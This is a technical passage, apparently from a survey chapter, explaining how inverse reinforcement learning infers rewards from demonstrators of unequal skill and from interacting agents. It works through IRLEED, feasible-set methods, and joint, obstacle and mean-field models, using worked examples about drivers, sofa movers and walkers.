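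Giving each group its own inverse temperature does not repair the original fit by itself, because equal weights with inverse temperatures of 4 and 0.5 explain the trips exactly as well as unequal weights with equal inverse temperatures. To tell the two explanations apart, the analyst needs trips that allow the groups to be compared, such as locals choosing between a rough road and a smooth one. The locals will take the smooth road on 98.2 per cent of those trips if the groups' tastes are equal, and on 62.2 per cent if the pooled weights are right.

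With only one agent, assuming the wrong inverse temperature does little harm. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, note that under the maximum causal entropy model, any error in the assumed value only rescales the inferred reward, which therefore still ranks all policies correctly. Problems arise when one fit combines data from sources of unequal reliability.

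Those sources may be different types of feedback from a single person. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) criticises the usual practice of assuming one constant for all types. It finds that overestimating people's rationality can make the learned reward much less accurate, and that fitting the constant to real data for each type helps even when people make systematic mistakes. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result, because that result assumes that the analyst knows the agent's policy exactly and can rescale the reward freely. An analyst who sees only a few choices and overestimates a person's skill will give too much weight to that person's mistakes as evidence of what they want.

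### Attention that varies by feature

Reliability can also vary within one person's demonstrations. *Robots That Know What to Ask* describes a person teaching a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a table. She keeps the cup upright and avoids collisions, but because she has so much to control, she passes a laptop at varying distances. Under a standard fit, she appears to care little about the laptop.

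The paper gives each feature j its own reliability β_j, so the probability of a trajectory is proportional to exp(Σ β_j θ_j f_j(τ)). When β_j is close to zero, every value of the weight θ_j makes the demonstrations about equally likely, so an agent that doesn't attend to the feature can't be distinguished from one that doesn't care about it.

To find the features a person neglected, the robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. Features that a person is controlling vary little. The robot compares this variation with simulations in which an agent did or did not care about the feature, and picks the set of neglected features that best explains it. It then tells the person which feature it is unsure about and asks for a second round of demonstrations. When it fits these, it gives that feature a high reliability instead of a low one.

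Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. When the robot named the neglected feature, their new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalised scale. New demonstrations made it worse by 0.018 when people had no guidance, and by 0.016 when they had watched the robot's own attempt first. The differences are statistically clear, though small. The experiment also made the robot's job easy, because it always named the right feature and the researchers had told participants beforehand to care about all four.

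### How an error in the human model reaches the reward

People also make mistakes that no value of the inverse temperature can describe, such as misjudging momentum or overvaluing the near future. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when the assumed model of behaviour is slightly wrong. They measured reward error as the squared distance between the inferred and true weights, and model error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between real and assumed behaviour.

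In the worst case, a tiny error in the assumed model of the demonstrator can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any environment with continuous actions, any dataset and any tolerance above zero, there is a demonstrator for whom the squared error in the reward is more than half the largest possible value. This demonstrator stays within the tolerance of the assumed model in every state and for every reward, and their most likely actions are exactly the recorded ones.

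The proof uses a demonstrator who departs from the model at exactly the recorded actions. In Hong and colleagues' illustration, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and the demonstrator prefers low numbers but overrates a tiny interval around one high number by a factor of a billion. The interval is so narrow that her overall behaviour hardly differs from the model, but if the dataset contains only that high number, the analyst infers that she prefers high numbers. Hong and colleagues consider such a demonstrator unlikely in practice.

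They then prove a more hopeful result for models whose log-probabilities curve downwards at a rate of at least c as the reward weights change, a condition called strong log-concavity. The expected squared error in the weights is then at most

(2/c) × (average divergence between real and assumed behaviour),

where the average runs over the states that the demonstrator visits. With plenty of data the reasoning is short. Wrong weights can win only by fitting the data better than the true weights do, and the most they can gain in fit is the divergence. But the curvature makes any weights at a distance x from the best fit lose at least (c/2) x² in log-likelihood, so the true weights cannot be far from the fitted ones.

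The example of the locals shows how loose the bound can be. An analyst who assumes an inverse temperature of 1 infers a weight of 4 on the view instead of 1, a squared error of 9. The divergence is 0.24. The curvature of the assumed model is the variance of the feature, which falls to about 0.018 at a weight of 4 because the choice is then nearly certain. With that value for c, the bound on the squared error is about 27.

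The condition fails if raising a reward makes an action first less attractive and then more attractive. Hong and colleagues give an example on a nine-cell grid, where going up from the centre is best when the unknown reward is low or high but not when it is in between.

They also bound the divergence for two mistakes, wrong beliefs about what actions lead to and a wrong discount factor. In both cases the divergence grows at most in proportion to the size of the mistake, but the multiplier can be very large. For wrong beliefs, the multiplier is 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) / (1 − discount)². Their test grids have five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount of 0.98, which gives a multiplier of 75,000.

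Their experiments are more reassuring than such numbers. In the grids, an agent could stop at a nearby cell worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal worth 3, and it moved in an unintended direction 30 per cent of the time. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated that risk, and others were short-sighted. In a lunar landing game, where the position of the landing pad had to be inferred, some demonstrators misjudged their engines and others had not finished learning to fly. In all these cases, when the divergence was small, the error in the inferred reward was also small.

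For a test with real behaviour, ten people played the landing game. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The error in the inferred position shrank as Hong and colleagues moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards the way people played. This supports the case for better models of behaviour, but each experiment had only one unknown number. The human test also didn't examine unequal skill, because the researchers trained a single policy on the combined recordings of all ten players.

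### Why small mistakes can still matter

Skalse and Abate measure reward error by comparing how two rewards rank policies. They object to using the distance between weights because doubling a reward moves it a long way without changing how it ranks policies, while two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together but rank policies in opposite orders. Their measure runs from 0 to 1, and at 0.5 two rewards have almost nothing in common.

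By that standard, an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can lead to a distance of 0.5 or more. This is because of potential shaping, a kind of bonus that assigns every place a number Φ and adds to each step's reward the discounted Φ of the next place minus the Φ of the current one. Over a trip these additions cancel, so behaviour does not change. If the analyst assumes a discount of 0.98 when the driver's is 0.99, they no longer cancel, and a remainder of 0.01 × Φ is left at each step. Because Φ can be arbitrarily large, the remainder can be much larger than the real reward. A similar argument applies to small errors about where actions lead.

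Hong and colleagues' curvature condition excludes this problem, because a bonus that never affects behaviour leaves the likelihood flat. The two papers therefore apply to different cases. A reward with two or three measured features leaves little room for such bonuses, and an analyst can check the curvature directly. A neural network that can give every step its own reward does not rule them out. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward is still among them.

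### IRLEED: bias and precision for every demonstrator

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, try to learn skill and reward together. Their method, IRLEED, requires a record of who gave each demonstration but no information about who is good. It describes demonstrator i with two quantities. A bias b_i shifts the reward she perceives from θ to θ + b_i, and an inverse temperature β_i, which they call precision, says how consistently she acts on what she perceives. Her policy is

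π_i(a | s) ∝ exp(β_i Q_i(s, a)),

where Q_i comes from the soft Bellman equations for the reward (θ + b_i) · f. A driver who believes that a tunnel is always jammed has a bias. One who means to take the tunnel and misses the turning has low precision.

IRLEED maximises the likelihood of all the demonstrations over θ and everyone's b_i and β_i. Write gap_i for demonstrator i's observed features minus the features that the model expects from her. The gradients are

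- for the shared weights θ: Σ β_i × gap_i
- for the bias b_i: β_i × gap_i
- for the precision β_i: (θ + b_i) · gap_i.

The shared weights thus respond most to the demonstrators with the highest estimated precision. Each bias moves to match its own demonstrator's features, as in an ordinary fit. A demonstrator's estimated precision falls when the model's policy would earn more than she did under her own perceived reward, and rises when the policy would earn less.

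Training alternates between computing each demonstrator's policy from the current estimates and adjusting the estimates by these gradients. In the grid experiments, Beliaev and Pedarsani first assumed that every demonstrator had no bias and a precision of 1, and adjusted θ until it settled. They then updated the biases and precisions, and ran the whole cycle twice.

In the town where locals made choices only about views and newcomers only about surfaces, this procedure would stop at the wrong answer. The first stage would find weights of 4 and 0.5, which match both groups' features exactly, so every gap would be zero and no bias or precision would change. If both groups made both kinds of choice, the first stage would set both weights to 1.40. The locals' precision would then correctly rise and the newcomers' would correctly fall, but the bias terms would also change and account for part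 of the difference in skill.

The likelihood cannot prevent this, because it depends only on the product β_i (θ + b_i). Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true weights maximise it, though not uniquely. IRLEED could even set the shared reward to zero and explain each demonstrator's behaviour by that person's bias alone, so they penalise large biases. As in the method for separating task from style, the shared reward becomes a kind of average, which is sensible if the demonstrators' mistakes point in different directions. But if every driver wrongly believes that the tunnel is jammed, the shared reward will wrongly show that drivers dislike tunnels.

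### What IRLEED gains

The grid experiments tested 121 combinations of average bias and precision, each with five simulated demonstrators who provided 40 trajectories apiece. On average, IRLEED's policy earned 30.3 per cent more reward than the policy from an ordinary maximum-entropy fit. The advantage was largest when demonstrators acted consistently on badly biased rewards. Their biases were random with an average of zero, which suits a method that averages them.

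For larger problems, Beliaev and Pedarsani added their two terms to inverse soft Q-learning, a method that trains one network to represent both reward and policy. They tested the modified method on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, with three demonstrators each. The table gives the reward earned as a multiple of the best demonstrator's.

| Demonstrators | Task | Average demonstrator | Inverse soft Q-learning | IRLEED |
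|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased and imprecise | Pole | 0.58 | 0.97 | 1.55 |
| Biased and imprecise | Landing | 0.46 | 0.68 | 1.28 |
| Biased but precise | Pole | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| Biased but precise | Landing | 0.57 | 0.94 | 1.30 |

IRLEED outperformed the best demonstrator in all four cases. With good demonstrators it made almost no difference. The researchers created the flawed demonstrators by adding random errors to a good agent's action values. This version of IRLEED represents bias the same way, so the test shows how well the method can work when its model of error is right.

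They also combined games played by a trained program with games played by skilled people. IRLEED scored 910 on the combined *Space Invaders* data, against 755 for inverse soft Q-learning, and 9,336 against 8,182 on *Qbert*. On the program's games alone, the two methods were about equal. The gain probably has little to do with skill, because the people had scored higher than the program. The people's games came from screenshots of a web browser, with different colours and timing, and IRLEED seems to have treated this mismatch as a bias. This makes IRLEED useful for messy data, but it also means that a demonstrator with a large estimated bias is not necessarily bad at the task.

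In a simulated hopping task, the data were one trajectory each from a good, a middling and a very poor policy. IRLEED outperformed inverse soft Q-learning on this mixture but did worse than training on the good trajectory alone, so it would have been better to identify the best demonstrator and discard the others.

Beliaev and Pedarsani offer no guarantee that IRLEED recovers a better reward than a pooled fit, and they examined the recovered reward only in the grid. Their other results are about the learned policy's performance, which is weaker evidence about the reward.

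### Ruling rewards out instead of fitting one

IRLEED infers skill from the demonstrations, whereas Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, ask the analyst to supply it. For each demonstrator k, the analyst declares a bound ε_k on how much reward that demonstrator could be losing compared with the best possible behaviour. A reward function is feasible if no demonstrator would lose more than their bound under it.

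They describe behaviour by its occupancy d, the discounted share of time that an agent spends on each pair of state and action. The expected reward is then the sum r · d, and the feasible rewards are those for which

(best achievable reward under r) − r · d_k ≤ ε_k for every demonstrator k.

The best achievable reward depends on r, but a standard reformulation makes the problem linear. The variables are r and a value for every state, and each value must be at least the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, whatever the action. These values are never below the best achievable reward, so if the bound holds for them, it holds for the true optimum. Each demonstrator adds one linear constraint, and ordinary linear programming can search the set. Rewards must be non-negative and add up to 1, since otherwise shrinking them would satisfy any bound.

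Suppose a driver can take one of three roads. The true reward is 1 for the river road and 0 for the avenue or the back streets. Ann splits her trips evenly between the river road and the avenue, and Beth splits hers evenly between the river road and the back streets. Each loses an average of 0.5 per trip compared with always taking the river road, and the analyst sets a bound of 0.5 on each driver's loss. If only the avenue had a reward of 1, Ann would lose 0.5 but Beth would lose 1, so Beth's bound rules out that reward. Ann's bound likewise rules out a reward for the back streets alone. Although neither driver is good, their two bounds together rule out more rewards than either does alone.

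They still allow some wrong rewards. Under a reward of 0.5 for the avenue, 0.5 for the back streets and nothing for the river road, each driver would lose only 0.25. A reward that is equal for all three roads is always feasible too. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the feasible reward under which the average demonstrator most outperforms a baseline policy known to be worse, or random choice if there is no such policy. With random choice as the baseline, this rule selects the true reward in the example.

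### What the theorems promise

Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the feasible set, and it shrinks the set if the new demonstrator's loss would exceed her bound under some reward in it. The theorems concern how close the set comes to the rewards that make truly optimal behaviour optimal. Kim and colleagues measure this by the gap, which is the most that optimal behaviour could lose under any reward still in the set. Both guarantees assume that the declared bounds are correct.

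Theorem 3.6 covers demonstrators who are nearly optimal, alone or in combination. The gap is at most the distance between a blend's occupancy and the optimal one, plus the blend's average bound, for whichever blend of demonstrators makes this sum smallest.

Theorem 3.7 requires that for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator lets us rule it out. She need not be close to optimal. The argument starts from a reward that correctly ranks optimal behaviour as best and under which she already loses almost as much as her bound allows. If optimal behaviour outperforms her by more under the wrong reward than under this one, her loss exceeds the bound, and the wrong reward is excluded from the set. If every reward under which optimal behaviour loses more than δ can be excluded this way, the gap is at most δ. A finite number of demonstrators can be enough, but their bounds have to be nearly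 exact, because a demonstrator whose loss is well below her bound doesn't rule out any wrong rewards.

### Outvoting the good driver

Maximum-entropy fits can fail even where Theorem 3.6 guarantees a small gap. Proposition 3.9 proves this for fits in which the analyst sets each inverse temperature in advance from the declared bound, and for fits to rankings of demonstrations.

The proof for maximum entropy, in the paper's Appendix I, uses an example with two roads, where the fast road is better under the true reward. One careful driver takes the fast road on all but a small share δ of her trips, so her bound is δ. The other drivers always take the slow road, and their bound is 1, which allows any behaviour. The total in Theorem 3.6 is at most 3δ. Enough slow drivers will make the fitted reward favour the slow road by any chosen amount below 1, whatever positive inverse temperatures the analyst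 sets. Making δ smaller does not remove this error.

A small number of slow drivers can make the fit favour the slow road. Suppose the careful driver takes the fast road on 90 per cent of her trips and has an inverse temperature of 4, while the slow drivers each have an inverse temperature of 0.5 and record as many trips as she does. The fit favours the fast road when there are six slow drivers, but switches to the slow road when there are seven. With 17, it puts the slow road ahead by about 0.78 out of a maximum of 1.

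An analyst could avoid this problem by giving the slow drivers an inverse temperature of zero, which removes their influence. Estimating the inverse temperatures would make the problem worse, because they measure consistency, and a driver who consistently makes the wrong choice looks like an expert. Even with one careful and one slow driver, the likelihood is highest if the slow road is better, the slow driver is perfectly skilled and the careful driver chooses at random. IRLEED, which Kim and colleagues did not test, could model the slow drivers as biased, but its penalty on bias would tend to favour the road that most drivers take.

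The number of drivers who favour each road can also influence the feasible-set method. With seven slow drivers and random choice as the baseline, the selection rule favours the slow road as far as the constraints allow. The careful driver's bound of 0.1 limits the slow road's advantage in reward to 0.11, so the gap is small, as promised. But a program that maximised this reward would take the slow road every time. The gap measures how bad optimal behaviour looks under the learned reward, not how badly a program that maximises that reward would behave. A baseline that always took the slow road would fix the example, but the analyst would have to know that the slow road is bad.

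### Portals and arithmetic

Kim and colleagues tested the method on grids of 400 cells with 20 portals that move an agent from one cell to another. In one series, each new demonstrator knew how to use one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal, and no two knew the same one. Each demonstrator gave 100 trajectories. The table shows how much the optimal policy loses under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

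| Demonstrators | Number | Feasible set | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing knowledge | 1 | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| Increasing knowledge | 20 | 0.002 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| One portal each | 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

The second series supports the idea behind Theorem 3.7, since the loss fell by almost 90% even though no demonstrator was better than the first. The comparison with maximum entropy is less informative because every demonstrator had an inverse temperature of 1, so the maximum-entropy method was an ordinary pooled fit that made no allowance for skill. A reward that valued everything equally would also have scored zero, the best possible result, on this measure.

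The experiment with a language model avoids that weakness. The task was to solve arithmetic problems by calling five tools, such as addition and division, in the right order. Each of five artificial demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to score solutions, and counted how often it scored a correct solution higher than one with a single wrong tool. A model that gave every solution the same score would get 50 per cent if ties counted as half.

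The feasible-set method rose from 63.7 per cent with one demonstrator to 75.2 per cent with all five, and averaged 70.2 per cent. Maximum entropy averaged 32.3 per cent, worse than having no preferences at all. Part of the difference may come from extra information, because the feasible-set method also received a baseline solution to each problem in which every tool was "unknown", and learned to score demonstrators above it. The maximum-entropy fit had no such example of what to avoid, and most demonstrators wrote "unknown" most of the time.

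### The price of declaring skill

The guarantees depend on bounds that an analyst rarely knows. If she declared 0.25 for Ann and Beth instead of 0.5, the true reward would be excluded because it breaks both constraints. The reward that assigns zero to the river road would remain, because under it each of them falls exactly 0.25 short of optimal. Bounds that are too loose are safer but rule out few rewards, and a bound of 1 rules out none.

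Both experiments used a bound of 0.1 for every demonstrator, even the optimal one, so the method can work without exact values. When the true bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. This requires an independent way to recognise good performance. A taxi company could measure how many minutes each driver wastes, but this gives the right bound only if time is all that matters. A company that already knew that would have little need to infer the reward.

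Comparisons between demonstrators may be easier to obtain. A driving instructor who cannot say how far a pupil falls short of perfection may still know that one pupil drives better than another. Kim and colleagues show how to add this judgement as a linear constraint that requires the better driver to receive more reward by at least a stated margin. A positive margin also rules out the reward function that values everything equally. But the instructor's judgement has to be correct under the true reward, and the analyst still has to choose the size of the margin.

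## What happens when all agents are given one interaction model

In the examples so far, one driver's choice of road has not affected what another driver could gain from her own. Two people who meet in a narrow corridor do affect each other, because neither can use a gap if the other steps into it. To infer their rewards, an analyst also needs an interaction model.

The number of possible outcomes grows quickly as agents are added. Four walkers with ten possible paths each have 10,000 combined outcomes. Researchers therefore often apply one simple rule to everyone. Some treat all the agents as a single decision-maker, some treat everyone but the agent under study as a moving obstacle, and some treat the agents as interchangeable members of a crowd.

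### One decision-maker for a whole corridor

A coordinated joint model treats all agents as one decision-maker who chooses everyone's actions for a common reward. It requires no new theory, because the analyst can treat the agents' combined behavior as one trajectory, sum their features, and fit the weights as usual.

Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues (2016), in *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used such a model to steer a robotic wheelchair through an office. A robot that predicts where people will walk before planning its own path faces a circular problem, because people will react to its path and it will then have to react to theirs. The researchers avoided this by predicting everyone's path at once, including the robot's, and having the robot follow the path predicted for it.

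They call the combined paths of everyone in an encounter a composite trajectory, and make its probability proportional to exp(−θ · f), where θ now holds costs instead of rewards. The features f are travel time, squared speed, squared acceleration, closeness to other people, and closeness to walls and other obstacles. Each feature is summed over everyone present, and the same weights apply to everyone. Because paths are continuous curves, the researchers estimate the expected features by sampling. People also choose whether to pass each other on the left or the right, and the paths for one choice can't be gradually shifted into those for the other without a collision. A second maximum-entropy model, with its own weights, assigns a probability to each combination of these choices. Its features include the side on which people pass and whether anyone walks through the middle of a group.

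Adding up the agents' features builds in the strong assumption that people value a second of a stranger's time exactly as much as a second of their own. Under this assumption, a person who is late for a train should step aside whenever doing so saves someone out for a stroll more time than she would lose. Kretzschmar and colleagues explicitly assume cooperation, meaning that people act so that everyone can reach their destination as comfortably as possible. They consider this reasonable in normal conditions but name evacuations as an exception, because people who each try to save themselves would call for a game-theoretic model.

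They tested the model on two sets of recordings. The first contained 81 composite trajectories of four people who spent an hour walking between numbered spots, where they had to memorise newspaper articles so that they would not think about how they walked. The second contained 71, each with three to five people at a hotel entrance. The model predicted people's positions in unseen encounters more accurately than three rivals, one of which treats pedestrians as particles that repel one another. Ten people also watched animations and judged whether each showed humans or a program. They judged 79 per cent of the real recordings, 68 per cent of the model's paths and 35 per cent of the particle model's paths to be human.

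These results support the model as a predictor of ordinary walking. They are weaker evidence that the walkers shared a reward, because none of the rival models inferred a separate reward for each person. In one trial with the wheelchair, a pedestrian insisted on passing an obstacle on the side the robot had chosen. The robot updated its prediction, changed its plan and gave way. Replanning several times a second protects a robot from the worst effects of a wrong interaction model, but it does not help an analyst learn what the pedestrian values.

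### Two movers and a sofa

An invented example shows how the wrong interaction model distorts a reward. Two movers carry a sofa down a corridor, and each gives it a sideways push. The pushes are u1 and u2, positive to the left and negative to the right. Pushing takes effort, and the sofa drifts if the pushes do not cancel out. Both movers share the reward

−a(u1² + u2²) − b(u1 + u2)²,

with a weight a of 1 on effort and a weight b of 3 on drift.

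If one decision-maker controls both movers, the probability of a pair of pushes is proportional to the exponential of this reward, which gives a two-dimensional bell curve. Each push has variance (a + b) / (2a(a + 2b)) = 2/7, and the correlation between them is −b/(a + b) = −0.75. A hard push to the left does little damage because the other mover usually pushes to the right at the same time.

Suppose that neither mover can tell what the other will do. They are in a logit equilibrium if each chooses noisily, favouring pushes with higher expected reward given the other's equally noisy choices. Since the other's push averages zero, the expected reward of pushing u1 is −(a + b)u1² plus a constant. Each push therefore has variance 1/(2(a + b)) = 1/8, and the correlation is zero. These movers dislike drift as much as the coordinated ones, but they can limit it only by pushing gently.

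An analyst who fits a coordinated joint model to the independent movers has to match a variance of 1/8 and a correlation of zero. Only the weights a = 4 and b = 0 do so. They match the data perfectly, so the fit gives no sign of a problem, but they describe two people who strongly dislike effort and don't care where the sofa goes. If one mover visibly stumbled and pushed 1 unit to the left, the other would on average push 0.75 units to the right, whereas the fitted model predicts no response.

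The opposite mistake is to fit an independent model to coordinated movers. Only the sum a + b affects behaviour in that model, and a variance of 2/7 requires a sum of 1.75 instead of 4. The coordinated movers therefore look careless, even though their sofa drifts less: the variance of u1 + u2 is 1/7, against 1/4 for the independent pair. The analyst can detect this mistake, because independent movers would not produce a correlation of −0.75.

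All the evidence so far came from random variation around an average push of zero. If the sofa instead often starts a known distance d off its line, the drift term becomes −b(u1 + u2 − d)². Each mover then makes up bd/(a + 2b) on average, or three sevenths of the distance, whether or not the two coordinate, and this average can be used to work out the ratio of b to a. When the distances are large, a coordinated joint model fitted to the independent movers returns the correct weights, a = 1 and b = 3. When they are 1 unit to either side, it returns 1.73 and 1.96. An independent model fitted to the coordinated movers gives the correct ratio at any distance other than zero, but shrinks both weights to 44 per cent of their true values.

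The coordinated joint model is therefore most misleading when agents' average behaviour carries little information about how they affect each other. Pedestrians on a collision course step aside on average, which may limit the error in studies like that of Kretzschmar and colleagues.

### Everyone else as a moving obstacle

A second shortcut reduces the problem to a single agent by fitting a reward to one agent at a time and treating the recorded paths of all the others as fixed. Neumeyer, Oliehoek and Gavrila (2021) point out in *General-Sum Multi-Agent Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* that two driving studies use this shortcut to infer drivers' rewards but predict traffic with models in which drivers respond to one another.

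Robots that plan this way tend to get stuck in crowds. Kretzschmar and colleagues simulated a planner that predicted people would keep walking at a constant velocity. When it had to stay at least 0.8 metres away from them, it found no path and stood still 60 per cent of the time. When the required distance was 0.2 metres, it kept moving, but its closest distance to a person averaged 0.16 metres across the test scenarios. The coordinated joint model never got stuck, and its closest distance averaged 0.34 metres. The test replayed recordings of two pedestrians who had been making room for a third, so they behaved much as the joint model predicts.

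The obstacle model causes a different problem when it is used to infer a reward. It uses the path that the other agent actually took, so it assumes that the agent under study knew that path in advance. This does no harm for the coordinated movers, because each push does take account of the other. The independent movers cannot foresee each other's random pushes, so they do not respond to them. If the sofa starts on its line, the obstacle model attributes this lack of response to indifference and returns a weight of zero on drift. If the sofa starts far off its line, the average pushes show that the movers do care about drift, so the model treats the missing responses as extra noise and shrinks both weights.

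The table gives the inferred weights on effort and drift. The true weights are 1 and 3 throughout.

| Movers | Fitted model | Sofa starts on its line | Sofa starts far off its line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Coordinated joint | 4 and 0 | 1 and 3 |
| Independent | Moving obstacle | 4 and 0 | 0.64 and 1.92 |
| Coordinated | Independent | any two adding up to 1.75 | 0.44 and 1.31 |
| Coordinated | Moving obstacle | 1 and 3 | 1 and 3 |

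### Simulated walkers

Muench, Oliehoek and Gavrila measured such errors in *Diversity in Action*, using agents that take many steps instead of one. Two simulated walkers start 40 units apart and have 14 steps to approach a common goal. Their shared reward puts a weight of −0.2 on the squared distance from the goal, −1 on the squared length of each step, and −3 on the squared length of the sum of their two steps. The last penalty is smallest when the walkers step in opposite directions, so it draws them towards each other, like friends who want to walk as a group. The Laplace approximation is exact because all the terms are quadratic.

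The researchers ran 2,000 simulated walks with a coordinated joint model and 2,000 with independent walkers. The average paths were practically identical, but the coordinated walkers' actions had 1.9 times the variance of the independent walkers' actions. The correlation between the two walkers' deviations from the average was −0.7 for the coordinated pair and −0.1 for the independent pair.

These figures agree well with the sofa example, where an independent mover's pushes vary only as much as a coordinated mover's do when her partner's push is held fixed. The coordinated mover's overall variance is therefore 1/(1 − correlation²) times the independent mover's, or 1.96 times for a correlation of −0.7.

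Muench and colleagues' independent model recovered the true weights of 0.2, 1.0 and 3.0 (minus signs omitted) when fitted to the independent walkers, but returned 0.1, 0.5 and 1.6 when fitted to the coordinated walkers. As with a sofa that starts far off its line, the model could estimate the ratios between the weights from the average paths, but the extra variance roughly halved every weight. An analyst would therefore rank paths almost correctly but think the walkers about half as reliable as they are.

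Muench and colleagues do not report the reverse test, which would fit a coordinated joint model to independent walkers. The sofa example suggests that such a model might have done fairly well here, because the walkers start so far from their goal.

The obstacle model was tested on independent walkers, this time with a different reward for each. The table shows the size of the weights. The inferred values are rough averages over three repetitions, which differed very little.

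| Weight on | Walker 1, true | Walker 1, inferred | Walker 2, true | Walker 2, inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the goal | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Length of steps | 1.50 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Steps added together | 2.50 | 1.95 | 3.00 | 2.05 |

Every weight shrank to between about 0.61 and 0.78 times its true value. Because the weights shrank by different proportions, changing the inverse temperature cannot correct them. The first walker's weight on moving in step with her companion is 6.3 times her weight on distance from the goal, but the ratio is 7.9 under the obstacle model, so she would seem to care more about company, relative to reaching the goal, than she does.

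In another simulation, a pedestrian uses a zebra crossing while a car waits. One version of the pedestrian cares only about her own walk and crosses at her most comfortable pace. The other also values the car's progress, and speeds up at the start to clear the way. A coordinated joint model fits neither version, because it would require the pedestrian and the driver to each fully share the other's reward.

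All of this evidence comes from simulated agents that followed one model or the other exactly. It shows how large the errors can be when an analyst picks the wrong model, but not which model real pedestrians and drivers follow. Muench and colleagues left tests on real traffic for later work.

### Flocks of identical agents

An analyst can, at least in principle, consider each agent separately in a pair or small group, but not in a flock of birds. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Swarm Systems*, Šošić, KhudaBukhsh and colleagues (2016) assume that the members of a swarm are interchangeable. Under this assumption, all members move and perceive in the same way, and if two of them swapped places, each would observe what the other had observed. The model also gives all members the same reward function, which depends only on what an agent can observe nearby.

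All agents then provably expect the same future reward from the same observation, as long as the starting arrangement does not favour any of them. An analyst can therefore apply an ordinary single-agent method and average the features over the swarm. Unlike a coordinated joint model, this one does not assume that agents care about each other. Each follows the policy that is best for itself when all the others follow it too.

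The first test used 200 simulated particles that kept turning towards the average heading of their neighbours, with some random error. From a single recorded run, the method learned a reward that was highest for particles aligned with their neighbours. Particles that followed this reward lined up much as the originals did, and the result was better when the features came from all the particles rather than just one. In the second test, each of 10,000 atoms on a grid adopted the majority state of its 24 nearest neighbours, and the method again learned a plausible reward. Both tests used Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, but the reduction to a single agent would also work with maximum entropy.

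The particles and atoms were identical by design, so the tests could not show what happens when a few birds know the way and the rest follow them. Averaging the features would then give leaders and followers the same reward and cause the errors that come from pooling different preferences. Šošić and colleagues also note that some groups may be controlled by a central planner that sees everything, and a reward based on local observations may not be able to reproduce their behaviour.

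### Crowds as a mean field

Mean-field games simplify large populations further by having each agent respond only to the mean field, which is the share of the population in each state. A driver, for instance, considers how crowded each road is but not who is on it. *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2021) gives all agents the same possible states, available actions and reward function.

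Yang, Ye and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Deep Mean Field Games for Modeling Large Population Behavior*, applied the idea to social media. The state is the share of users posting on each topic, and an action is a full set of probabilities that users move from one topic to another. They used the maximum-entropy method and a neural network to fit a reward averaged over the whole population. The fitted model was better than the comparison methods at predicting how users would spread across topics.

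Such a fit treats the population as a single decision-maker, just as the coordinated joint model treats two movers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* that this is valid in general only if the agents cooperate fully. A single decision-maker would account for how moving the crowd changes conditions for everyone in it, but an individual agent has almost no effect on the crowd and so has no reason to consider that effect.

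Suppose the river road is worth 10 more than the alternative when it is empty, and its value to each driver falls by 20 times the share of drivers who use it. If each driver maximises their own reward without error, drivers fill the road until its advantage disappears, which happens when half of them use it. The average reward is highest when only a quarter use it. An analyst who sees half of the drivers on the river road and assumes that they maximise the average reward will infer that the road's value falls by 10 times the share, instead of 20.

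The inferred reward predicts the traffic correctly, even if the river road's initial advantage changes. But it understates by half the harm that drivers do to one another, and it makes the current traffic look ideal. A town that relied on it would see no reason to limit access to the river road, although halving the traffic there would raise the average driver's reward from 0 to 1.25.

Chen and colleagues proposed inferring the reward from individuals' trajectories instead, assuming that each individual responds as well as she can to the observed crowd. They compared the two approaches on five simulated problems with 100 agents each. In the three problems without full cooperation, which included investment decisions and the spread of malware, the individual approach came close to the behaviour that the true reward produces, while the population approach was further off. The gap remained when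 they changed how actions led from one state to the next. In the two cooperative problems both approaches worked, but the individual one needed less data because each run of the simulation provides 100 individual trajectories and only one population trajectory.

Holding the observed crowd fixed resembles the obstacle model, but it is much safer in a large population. The obstacle model failed because the independent movers could not foresee each other's random pushes. In a crowd of thousands, these random deviations largely cancel out, so each agent can know almost exactly what she is responding to.

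### When a shared model is reasonable

Muench and colleagues recommend a coordinated joint model when one controller directs all the agents, as a computer might direct the robots in a warehouse, and an independent model when each agent decides for itself. Movers who call out every step come close to having one controller. Strangers in an office corridor decide for themselves, but a coordinated joint model may still predict them well because they have similar aims, have little to lose by being polite, and make room for each other in visible ways.

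Treating another agent as an obstacle is sensible when that agent cannot react, like a tram, or when the agent under study sees the other's move before choosing her own. A mean-field model requires many similar agents, each with little individual influence.

The choice also matters less to an analyst who only wants to predict average paths in familiar conditions. Coordinated and independent movers correct the sofa's position by the same amount on average, as long as they share a reward. The averages differ when agents pursue separate interests. In the river road example, a single decision-maker with the drivers' true reward would send only half as many drivers down the road as choose it themselves.

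### What recent work still assumes

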